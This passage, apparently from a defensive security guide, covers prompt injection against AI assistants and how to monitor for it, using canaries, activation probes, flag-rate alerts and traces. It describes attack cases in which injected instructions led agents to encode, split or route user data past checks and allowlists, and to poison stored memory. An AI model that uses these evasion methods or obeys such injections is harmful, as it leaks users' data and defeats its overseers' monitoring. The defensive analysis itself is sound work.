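ShadowLeak also shows that data can get past a check even when the check is placed where the data leaves. Radware found that the agent would not put raw personal details in the address, but complied once the injection told it to encode them first and presented the encoding as a security measure. According to Radware, the software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

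The encoding was base64, which a scanner can decode. But a language model can also follow instructions to transform data in ways the scanner's developers never thought of, such as translating a fact, paraphrasing it or replacing words according to a scheme the attacker has invented. These transformations evade the retailer's table of hashed records especially easily because it matches only exact values.

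A leaked string may also give access to data without containing any. Willison explains that in the Copilot Cowork case, an injection could leak download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. Anyone who has such a link can use it, so the attacker could fetch the file later. A recogniser for names and addresses would find nothing in the link, so operators need to treat these links as secrets.

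In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) try to avoid the problem by examining the model before it writes anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. They record the activations from the last quarter of the layers at the end of the prompt and measure how far these are from the values for harmless prompts. A small neural network then uses the distances to decide whether to raise an alarm. The method is meant to detect that the model is drawing on a credential, no matter how the model later writes it.

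The probe reached an F1 of 0.990 with a false-positive rate of 1.5% on prompts it had not trained on. Searching the output for the exact secret scored 0.51, and comparing by meaning scored 0.79. The probe also remained accurate when attacks asked for encodings that were not in its training data. In a separate single-turn benchmark, adding the probe to the rest of the system raised detection from 71% to 94% of attacks. It also raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 1.8%, which at the retailer's volume would mean about 900 false flags a day instead of 400.

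Chauhan and Revankar warn that these are laboratory results. They knew where in the prompt the credentials were, and they did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The method also needs access to the model's internals. A retailer that rents its model through an API lacks that access and has to rely on checks outside the model.

### Data that leaves in pieces

Splitting a secret defeats a scanner that examines each request separately. A four-character fragment of an API key has no recognisable format and is too short for an entropy test. Lan and colleagues found that the agent's first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent the data whole, and in 26.3% when it sent the data in four pieces.

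This drop overstates how well splitting hides a leak, because some of it comes from attacks that failed. Sending four requests in the right order is harder for a small model than sending one. Averaged over the configurations, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of the unsplit runs but only 77% of the split ones. Among the split runs that made contact, the first-request figure is about 34%.

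The reported figures also conflict with the measure's definition. Lan and colleagues' definition counts a run if any fragment of the data appears in the requests examined. Every run that counts after one request must still count after three, so the figure can only stay level or rise, but they report that it falls from 26.3% to 15.8%. The 26.3% is also puzzling under this definition, since a split attack that works should usually put a fragment in its first request. Either the software counted something else, or many of the requests carried no genuine fragment.

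The experiment shows that a small model can often be induced to leak data in several steps, and that the extra steps make the leak fail more often. It does not give a reliable estimate of how much leakage splitting the data hides. It also does not show split data getting past a scanner, because Lan and colleagues tested their content filters only on unsplit data.

ChatGPT, a commercial product, provides better evidence. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent leaked the data by opening the addresses that spelled it out, one character at a time. Radware reported the method in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December.

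None of those requests contained a name or a key, so even a perfect recogniser would have passed them all. The pattern across requests was much easier to spot, since few legitimate tasks require an assistant to open a dozen nearly identical addresses on an unfamiliar server. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests within a session and limiting how many the agent can make. The retailer could also join the arguments of all the fetches for one ticket and scan them as a single text. This would catch crude splitting, but an attacker could evade it by padding the fragments or spreading them over several tickets.

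### Checking the destination

A destination check considers where a request is going and ignores its content, so encoding or splitting the data makes no difference. In its simplest form, the operator writes an allowlist of permitted domains and blocks requests to all others. Lan and colleagues compared such a list with other defences, using 30 runs for each and an attack that had always succeeded without a defence:

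| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Attempts blocked | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Security rules in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Marking of untrusted text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Security rules and marking | 56.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 100% | 0% |
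| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | No attempts | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | No attempts | 0% |

In the allowlist row, the agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and the list blocked every attempt. But Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforced the list correctly. The filter for suspicious addresses had an easier test than its score suggests, because one of its rules blocks addresses containing certain words, and the attacker's address in the paper's examples contains one of them.

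The rows for the two content filters do not show how much such filters catch. With the keyword filter, the agent tried to send data in only 7 of 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that it sometimes rewrote the secret in a form the filter did not recognise. If so, the rewritten data should have got out, yet no data was recorded leaving in any run. With the entropy filter, the agent made no attempts, so there was nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings because of the monitoring. But the filter runs after the model has written its request and should not affect what the model writes, so something else about those runs probably changed.

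They also report no false positives in 120 runs with harmless pages. In those runs, a false positive would have been a request to the attacker's own server, which an agent has no reason to contact unless an injection names it. A real operator does not know that server in advance and has to judge every unfamiliar destination. If 1% of the retailer's 50,000 daily requests involve a legitimate link to an unlisted site, such as a customer's photo of a damaged parcel, the allowlist would block 500 legitimate fetches a day, and each attack would be hidden among them.

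Adding more domains reduces these errors but creates new exits, because many respectable sites will store or forward whatever someone sends them. Willison has collected several examples:

- Salesforce's Agentforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received customer data there (September 2025).
- Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included in its default list a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests (November 2025).
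- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and loading an address there could submit a form to the attacker (January 2026).
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own API. An injection supplied the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account (January 2026).

Redirects can also get data past an address check. Tenable (2025) found that an earlier version of ChatGPT's address check accepted links on bing.com that redirected to other sites. A check that examines only the first domain allows the request, and the data is then sent on to the second. An operator should therefore check each address in a redirect chain before following it.

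OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter test that the company now applies. The agent may automatically fetch an address only if an independent web index already contains that exact address. A crawler builds the index from public pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain private data from a conversation. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

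This rule would block the retailer's example attack, because no crawler would have found an address containing that customer's record. It works without a list of trusted companies or a way to recognise the data. But the retailer's assistant works unattended, so no user would see a warning. The retailer would have to block unknown addresses or send them to staff. Those addresses would include genuine parcel-tracking links that are unique to one customer and so absent from any public index.

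OpenAI claims only that the rule guards against quiet leaks through the address itself. The rule does not make the page trustworthy or free of injections. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that even indexed addresses can leak small amounts of data. An attacker whose site has many indexed pages can assign a meaning to each and have the agent open the ones that convey the data. OpenAI also acknowledges this in its technical paper.

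A limit on requests keeps such a leak small. If the agent can choose among 32 pages, each visit conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a limit of three fetches per ticket would leak 15 bits, less than half of the number. Embrace The Red suggests refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, which makes it harder to send repeated characters. The post also warns that developers may not apply the check everywhere. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

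Anthropic has a comparable rule for web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. The tool could open addresses entered by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the permission for links on fetched pages. A hostile site led Claude through a series of links whose order spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

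Willison had earlier noticed that many applications paste outside text into the part of the prompt reserved for the user's message. If the retailer's software did this with customers' emails, the tool would treat a link from an attacker as one the user had supplied.

The surest destination check is to block every destination. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques.

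### Canaries

A canary is a planted fake secret with no legitimate use. If it appears in outgoing text, something has almost certainly gone wrong, so canaries produce few false alarms. The operator also knows the exact string to look for.

A canary has to look real, or an attacker can tell the model to skip it. Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows another in real keys of a given format, then generate fake credentials from those counts. They add random noise to the counts so that no single real key has much influence on the fakes.

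They also give a formula for the chance of detection. Suppose the model can see m real secrets and k canaries, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart takes one at random. If the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then:

P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With 3 real secrets, 9 canaries and a 2% miss rate, the chance of catching an attacker who takes one secret at random is 9/12 × 0.98 = 73.5%. Tripling the canaries to 27 raises it to 88.2%. It can never exceed 98%, because the detector misses 2% of leaked canaries. An attacker who takes more than one secret is more likely to be caught. The chance that two random picks out of the 12 are both real is 3/12 × 2/11, or about 4.5%.

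The formula no longer holds when the attacker can identify the real secret. If the context says which key opens the customer database, the attacker can use the injection to request that key and avoid the canaries, however many there are. Chauhan and Revankar treat such a label as a deployment error, but it is an easy one to make because an agent that handles its own keys has to know which key belongs to which tool.

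It is better to keep the real keys in the software that runs the tools and give the model only canaries. Then m is 0, the formula gives 98%, and the stolen string is useless to the attacker.

Encoding is still a problem, since a transformation that hides one canary from the scanner will hide the others too. In Chauhan and Revankar's single-turn benchmark, a text search for canaries caught only 30% of attacks, with no false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts. An operator can partly compensate by planting a fake key that triggers an alarm when anyone tries to log in with it, even if the key was encoded when it leaked or left through an unmonitored channel.

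Canaries are less useful for customer records. If the retailer hides 100 fake customers among a million real ones, an attacker who steals one random record has a 0.01% chance of picking a fake. An attacker who copies 10,000 random records has about a 63% chance of taking at least one. Fake records can therefore expose bulk theft, but they would not catch the injection in the retailer example, which steals only one record.

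### Keeping a running total

An attacker who extracts secrets a little at a time may never send anything that looks suspicious by itself. Chauhan and Revankar's third monitor estimates how much each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. A trained model compares how well the reply fits the real secrets with how well it fits 16 sets of decoys, and gives a higher score the better it fits the real ones, up to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The system starts removing suspicious words when the total reaches 90% of a budget and blocks the reply at 100%.

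This monitor cannot catch a large leak in a single reply because each score is capped. With a budget of 10 bits, two replies can add at most 8.2 bits, so the system cannot intervene before the third. Chauhan and Revankar rely on the canaries and the activation probe to catch sudden leaks.

The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns were attempts to extract a small part of a secret. Cumulative scoring detected 90% of the attacks, at around the ninth turn. LlamaGuard, a classifier applied to each turn separately, detected 12%, a canary detector 6%, and a search for the exact secret none.

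The comparison supports counting across turns, but the 90% is rough. With 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the conversations themselves and call the evidence preliminary. Most of the missed attacks came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the budget. Starting a new session also resets the total.

The estimate is not a guaranteed maximum either, so a conversation may have leaked more than its score. The report of no false blocks is hard to interpret because every conversation in the test contained an attack. Harmless replies may also receive small scores, and at an average of 0.1 bits per reply, a harmless conversation would exhaust a 10-bit budget after 100 replies.

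For the retailer, the most serious gap is that the prototype scans the model's text but not the arguments of its tool calls, through which the customer's record leaves. Chauhan and Revankar say that a practical system should apply both canary detection and cumulative scoring to those arguments before the call runs. The retailer would also have to decide what to add up. An attacker can easily evade a total for each conversation by sending every email as a new ticket. A total for each customer record, counting everything sent to anyone except that customer, would still work if the attacker changed tickets or senders, but only if the system could recognise which record a fragment came from.

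### Harm without a leak

Some injections do not try to exfiltrate data. In *ZombieAgent*, Radware reports changing the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, which led it to give harmful, misleading advice. Lockdown Mode does not prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI notes that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behavior or the accuracy of its answer.

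At the retailer, an injection might make the assistant delete a complaint or promise an undeserved refund. If the reply goes to the right customer and contains only that customer's data, it should pass an outbound scan. The attack also leaks no canary and sends no request to an unfamiliar server.

Limits on what the assistant can do are more useful here. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes be fooled by dishonest customers. The worker's employer uses software to cap refunds so that one deceived worker cannot do much damage. The retailer could set a similar cap, alert someone when the assistant reaches it, and require approval for deletions. An attempted deletion also appears as a tool call, and its place in the sequence of steps may show that an email prompted it.

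A biased summary is harder to detect because the user asked for a summary, the assistant called no forbidden tool, and the text went to the right person. To find the bias, someone has to compare the summary with its source documents, including the one that contained the injection.

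## Alerts on the rate of flagged requests

The checks described so far judge one message, destination or conversation at a time, but an operator can also look for changes across all requests. The usual measure is the flag rate, the share of requests flagged in a given period. A sudden rise may mean that somebody is attacking the system repeatedly, even if no single flag is convincing. A lone injection hardly changes the rate, so these alerts help detect campaigns but not a single email that steals one customer's record.

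### What to count

The retailer can count three kinds of events:

- Input-filter flags on emails and other incoming text. These are attempted attacks and false alarms.
- Outbound-scan hits. These are rarer and more serious, because the data was already on its way out.
- Refused or failed tool calls, such as a lookup that the customer database rejects or a fetch that the allowlist blocks.

The retailer should count them separately, since a handful of outbound hits would disappear among hundreds of input flags.

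David C points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Someone emailing the retailer doesn't know what the lookup tool is called, which arguments it takes or which addresses the assistant may fetch. If the attacker guesses wrong, the model may call a tool that doesn't exist or request a record it has no permission to read. The error appears in the log even if the input filter didn't flag the email.

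There is some evidence that attackers work this way. The Cisco researchers quoted by SC Media say real adversaries rephrase refused requests and split tasks across several messages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a widely distributed injection that looked like a test, possibly to identify vulnerable systems before a more harmful attack. Automated attacks, such as those in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, also need many attempts.

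An attacker can do some of this work elsewhere, for example on a private copy of the same commercial model. An injection that the model ignores also produces no failed call. And tools often fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as an outage or a mistyped order number, so the retailer should count permission errors and calls to non-existent tools separately from timeouts.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per text or per request. One request may involve an email, a customer record and several web pages, and the filter checks each of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per text, a request containing five independent texts has about a 2% chance of a false flag. Liu (2026) measured this effect in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. One filter, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 30%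 of the harmless tool results, but 69% of the tasks contained at least one such flag.

The retailer can also compute the rate for each user, customer account, content source, tool and software version. A rise confined to one sender or website suggests the injection is coming from there, but one confined to a single software version more likely comes from a change the retailer made.

### Why staff cannot investigate every flag

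Suppose the retailer's input filter has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4% per request, both better than in the earlier example. If 5 of the 50,000 daily requests carry an injection, then:

- True flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 a day
- False flags: 49,995 × 0.004 ≈ 200 a day
- Precision: 4.5 / 204.5 ≈ 2.2%

At five minutes per flag, reading every flagged email would take 17 hours of staff time a day. Staff would find four or five injections, most of which the model had probably ignored. The retailer could automatically block flagged emails, but this would delay 200 genuine customers a day. Staff can instead leave most single flags alone and investigate when there are more flags than usual.

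Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated the same effect from the measured error rates of a filter they had trained. The filter's F1 was above 0.98 on held-out test data. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in 10 were an injection, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000. At the retailer's rate of one in 10,000, it would be below 1%. *PromptShield* (2025) therefore prioritizes a low false-positive rate over catching every attack.

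Some filters can achieve a false-positive rate of 0.4% on some text. Liu tested fifteen filters on harmless tool results from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 results, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 67% and JasperLS flagged 93%. The filters' rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to their rates on tool results, as ProtectAI v2 had flagged only 1.2% of business emails.

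Filters are especially likely to flag harmless text about security by mistake. Shire and Kim's best filter wrongly flagged 31% of such prompts from public collections. Training it on 419 more harmless examples nearly eliminated false flags on prompts written in the same style as those examples, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. The public prompts were chosen to be difficult, so that rate doesn't predict the rate for ordinary traffic. A software company's support desk would still receive more harmless prompts about security than a clothing shop would.

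### How common injections are

The rate of 5 in 50,000 is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published the share of requests to deployed commercial assistants that contain an injection. The available counts are of injections found on the public web.

In an April 2026 post, Google described a search of Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The actual injections included pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI summaries, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and these were crude. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and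 February 2026, but the post does not give the underlying counts, so the rise may be from a very small base.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) does report counts. A search of 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases found 27,860 matches. Semi-automated review confirmed 12,075 of these as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The other 57% of matches were harmless. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 tried to extract data. Many others were defensive, such as notices telling AI systems not to reuse personal information.

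The search would have missed any injection that used none of the listed phrases, so 8 per million is a lower bound for the pages searched. At that rate, if each of the 50,000 daily requests fetched one randomly chosen web page, the assistant would fetch a page containing an injection about every two and a half days. But the rate is weak evidence about the retailer's inbox, because Common Crawl contains no private email and an attacker who wants the retailer's customer data will write to the retailer.

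Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes lists of software risks, still ranks injection first for language-model applications. If attacks on the retailer arrive as isolated experiments, an alert on the flag rate will rarely have anything to detect. But the web data does contain signs of reuse. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they collected, and Forcepoint considers templates shared across domains a sign of organised tooling. Counting flags on near-identical texts could therefore reveal a campaign that doesn't show up in the total number of flags.

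### An hourly threshold

The retailer expects 204.5 flags a day, or about 8.5 an hour. If flags arrive independently at a steady average rate μ, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n flags) = e^(−μ) · μⁿ / n!

The operator picks a threshold that this background rarely reaches. With μ = 8.5, the chance of 18 or more flags in an hour is about 0.3%, so an alarm set at 18 goes off falsely about once every two weeks. Reading 18 flags takes an hour and a half, and the retailer's staff have time to do that every two weeks.

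If an attacker sends 20 injections an hour and the filter flags 90% of them, the expected count rises to 8.5 + 18 = 26.5, and the alarm goes off in about 97% of hours.

The attacker then rewrites the emails to resemble ordinary office procedure, and the filter flags only 10% of them. The expected hourly count is now 8.5 + 2 = 10.5, so the alarm goes off in about 2% of hours, and the first alarm comes after 45 hours on average. In that time, about 800 injections pass the filter, at 18 an hour. If 2% of those work, as in the earlier example, the attacker obtains 16 customers' records before the first alarm.

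The alert only counts the requests the filter flags and has no other information about the attack, so it fails when the filter fails. A filter's advertised recall may not predict how well it will do in use, because recall can vary greatly with the kind of text. Liu set each filter's threshold to give 1% false positives and measured recall on three collections. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo's tool results. Prismor caught 72% in AgentDojo and 15% in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both AgentDojo (82%) and τ-bench (100%), but caught only 38% in BIPIA. These attacks were all fixed in advance, and Liu expects lower recall against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

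The retailer can count outbound scan hits and failed calls without relying on the input filter. An attack that gets past the input filter may still cause dozens of refused lookups. These counts still miss an attack that uses only permitted tools and sends data in a form the outbound scan does not detect.

### Small and gradual rises

The hourly alert uses only the current hour's count, even though several hours with 12 flags each are more suspicious than one such hour. Two standard methods carry evidence forward from one hour to the next.

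The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent hours the most weight. If x_t is the number of flags in hour t, then:

E_t = w · x_t + (1 − w) · E_(t−1)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the average starts at the normal level of 8.5. With w = 0.2, the latest hour contributes a fifth of the new value. Averaging smooths out chance variation. A single hour's count has a standard deviation of √8.5, or about 2.9 flags. The standard deviation of the average settles at √(w / (2 − w)) = 1/3 of that, or about 1.0. A limit three standard deviations above normal is therefore about 11.4 for the average and 17.2 for a single hour. A smaller w makes smaller rises detectable but slows the reaction.

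The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess over a reference value k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with S_0 = 0

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a limit h. In a normal hour x_t is usually below k, so the sum falls back towards zero. It cannot fall below zero, so a quiet night can't offset an attack the next morning. For Poisson counts, the best reference value k for detecting a rise from μ₀ to μ₁ is (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀). For a rise from 8.5 to 10.5, this is about 9.5. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on monitoring industrial sensors, subtracts the normal average instead. This makes the sum more sensitive to small rises, but the sum also drifts upward more easily by chance, so it needs a higher limit.

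With the limits below, each alert raises roughly one false alarm every two weeks. The CUSUM figures are approximate and assume the sum is zero when the attack begins.

| Alert | Campaign with 90% flagged | Campaign with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more flags in an hour | Detected in the first hour 97% of the time | Detected after 45 hours on average |
| CUSUM with k = 9.5 and h = 17 | Detected in the first hour about half the time, and nearly always by the second | Detected after about 16 hours on average |
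| 226 or more flags in a day | Nearly always detected, at the end of the day | Detected on about 95% of full days, at the end of the day |

The fixed hourly threshold is better at detecting large bursts, and CUSUM is better at detecting small rises that last. An EWMA also suits small, lasting rises, and staff can read its value directly as a recent average number of flags. CUSUM gives investigators a rough estimate of when the rise began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the words of a single prompt, describes the usual rule of taking the last reset to zero as the moment the change began. The retailer could run an hourly threshold alongside CUSUM, but the two together would produce more false alarms than either alone.

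*Q-TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks against quantum encryption links, summarises how far CUSUM can be improved. If the normal and attack distributions are known and observations are independent, CUSUM is optimal in a worst-case sense. For long average intervals γ between false alarms, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below:

log γ / D(Q‖P)

D(Q‖P) measures how much the attack distribution Q differs from the normal distribution P. For the reworded campaign, it is about 0.22 per hour. Doubling the interval between false alarms from two weeks to four therefore adds only ln 2 / 0.22, or about three hours, to the detection delay. Shortening the delay substantially requires a filter that separates attacks from harmless requests more clearly.

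Using the filter's scores instead of its yes-or-no flags can help with that. Emails that score just under the filter's threshold add nothing to a count of flags, however many arrive. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to risk scores over the turns of a conversation. It converts each score r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. When the running sum nears its limit without reaching it, the system runs a further check. The retailer could keep a similar sum for each sender and have staff read a sample of messages when a sum nears its limit.

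No published account appears to report how often a flag-rate alert has caught injections in a live assistant, or how many false alarms it raised. The documentation for monitoring products describes the feature but reports no results. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails*, for example, explains how to follow security scores over time on a dashboard.

The closest results come from other fields. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) applied CUSUM to the errors of a model of normal network traffic, in 1,000 simulated runs that each switched from harmless traffic to an attack. CUSUM raised an alarm before the attack began in 1.2% of runs. It missed no attacks and took 18.5 steps on average to detect them, but each attack started abruptly and lasted 150 steps. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), on identifying ships by their radio signals, reports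 that the guaranteed false-alarm rate does not hold from one day to the next. Alerts on the rate of injection flags are likely to have the same problem.

### Daily cycles, repeated text and many groups

The example assumes a steady 8.5 flags an hour, but customers write more at noon than at night. Suppose the retailer handles 4,000 requests in the busiest hour and 400 in the quietest. The normal number of flags is then about 16 at noon and 1.6 at night. An alarm set at 18 flags an hour would go off falsely in more than a third of the noon hours, and at night it would catch the easily flagged campaign in only about two-thirds of hours.

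The usual remedy is to calculate the expected count for each hour as μ_t = n_t · p, where n_t is the number of requests in that hour and p is the normal flag rate. Thresholds of 29 at noon and 7 at night keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.3% in both hours. If the mix of requests also changes during the day, p needs a separate value for each hour of the week. The retailer should estimate p from weeks without a known attack, since a campaign in the training period would raise the baseline and hide the next campaign.

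The Poisson model also assumes that flags are independent, but they often are not. If the software tries a failed request three times, one harmless email produces three flags. If flags still average 8.5 an hour but arrive in groups of three, the count reaches 18 in about 7% of hours, causing a false alarm every 15 hours instead of every two weeks. A newsletter that many customers forward has a similar effect. The retailer can count identical texts once for the main alert and keep a separate count of repetitions, because a real attack campaign may also repeat the same text. It can also set the threshold from past hourly counts instead of the Poisson formula.

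Watching many groups multiplies false alarms, so each group needs a much stricter limit. If the retailer watches 200 content sources and each has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per hour, staff will receive about 15 false alarms a day. If the sources are equally busy, each normally produces about 0.04 flags an hour. Setting the alarm to go off when a source reaches three flags in an hour would then produce a false alarm about once in 17 days across all 200 sources.

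This can make a weak filter useful again. If the whole reworded campaign comes from one source, it produces an average of two flags an hour and reaches the limit of three in about a third of hours, whereas the total count caught it in only 2%. This works less well in practice, because a large share of customers use the same few email providers, and an attacker can use a new address for each message. If the campaign is spread evenly over the 200 sources, it adds only 0.01 flags an hour to each.

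Grouping requests by similarity means detection doesn't depend on who sent them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested this against people who spread a cyberattack over many separate conversations with an agent. The system stores each request with earlier requests of similar meaning and occasionally sends suspicious groups to a second monitor. It caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the system denied any one of its harmful requests. The tests also had only ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, so the gain for a retailer facing rare injections is uncertain.

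### When something else has changed

Most changes in the flag rate probably aren't caused by attacks. If a new version of the filter raises the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, for example, it adds 50 flags a day, slightly more than the 48 from the reworded campaign. A more sensitive alert will fire more often on such changes.

The retailer can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few days and compare their flags before switching. After the switch, it has to estimate the normal rate again and reset any EWMA or CUSUM. A product launch can also raise the flag rate by bringing in new kinds of text, and so can a routine correction. For example, if the retailer emails customers to ignore the previous instructions for returning a parcel, hundreds of replies may quote that email. Marking software releases, launches and mass mailings on the chart lets staff rule these causes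 out quickly. A rise in flags after a launch may still include attacks, since an attacker may also be testing the new product.

A sudden fall in flagged requests also needs an alert, because the filter may have crashed while the application continued without it, or a change in the email format may have left the filter with an empty text to check. If the retailer expects 8.5 flags an hour, an hour with none should occur by chance only about once in seven months. An alert at zero or one flag would give a false alarm about once in three weeks. At night, when the expected number is 1.6, an hour has a 19% chance of passing without flags, so the retailer should use a longer window.

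This alert detects a failing filter only when the number of flags drops to almost none. If the filter kept making its usual 200 false flags a day but missed every injection, the daily total would fall from 204.5 to 200. That drop would be lost in the ordinary variation of about 14 flags a day.

### Testing the detector with known attacks

To check whether recall has dropped, the operator needs requests it already knows are attacks. Langfuse suggests having people label a share of real requests and comparing their labels with the detector's scores. This works well for estimating false positives but is very slow for measuring recall, because staff would have to read an average of 10,000 of the retailer's requests to find one injection.

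The retailer can instead send its own test injections by the same route as customers' emails. They should go to a copy of the assistant that uses fake records and cannot reach real customers. The log identifies each test by a number the filter does not see, so staff can exclude the tests from the ordinary flag rate.

With 50 tests a day and 90% recall, the filter should miss about 5. An alarm set at 11 or more misses a day will go off falsely about once in 106 days. If recall drops to 70%, expected misses rise to 15, and the alarm goes off on about 92% of days. Detecting a smaller drop requires more tests or several days of results. Occasionally sending a burst of 20 tests an hour, and this time including them in the flag count, also checks that the rate alert reaches the person on duty.

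The tests have to look like the text the filter normally checks. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks were inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of those 53 and 56% of the ones it had never seen. The retailer should place its tests inside realistic customer emails, database records and web pages, and calculate recall for each, because a single average can hide a serious gap. One of Shire and Kim's filters caught only 43.5% of injections in computer code but nearly all of those in other subject areas.

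A fixed set of tests works well for detecting a broken filter, but it becomes less informative about new attacks over time, especially if the developers train the filter on it. The retailer can keep some tests unchanged for comparison and regularly replace the rest with newly written or automatically generated attacks. Even then, 90% recall on the tests does not guarantee 90% recall on the next real campaign, because the attacker may have found a wording that none of the tests use.

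## What a full request trace records and what it costs to keep

An alert on the flag rate can point staff to a suspicious hour. To find out what happened in a particular request, they need a trace, the linked record of everything the retailer's software did for that request. Each step in the trace, such as a model call or a tool call, has its own record, called a span.

### How separate records become one trace

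Each of the retailer's requests goes through several programs, including the mail system, the assistant, the customer database and the fetch tool. A span records one step of a request, and three identifiers in each span link the programs' records. The trace ID is the same for every step of the request, the span ID is unique to each step, and the parent ID is the span ID of the step that started this one. The first span has no parent. Each span also holds its start and end times and named details, such as which tool ran.

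OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes standards and software for collecting traces. Its *Context propagation* explains that when service A calls service B, A sends its trace ID and span ID with the call. B then creates a span with the same trace ID and enters A's span as the parent.

For calls over the web, W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard header for this purpose. One of its examples is:

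00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

The first two digits of the header give the format version. The trace ID and parent ID follow, and the last two digits hold flags. Only one flag is defined so far, 01, which means the caller may have recorded its own step. If a program in the middle drops the header, the next program starts a new trace, and the record of the request splits in two.

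OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the steps of a language-model application. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows the resulting tree, with one span for the agent's whole run and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool call. A tool call and the model call that requested it therefore have the same parent. They are linked by a tool-call ID that appears in both the model's output and the tool's span.

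These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names may change, so a saved search can stop returning results after a software update.

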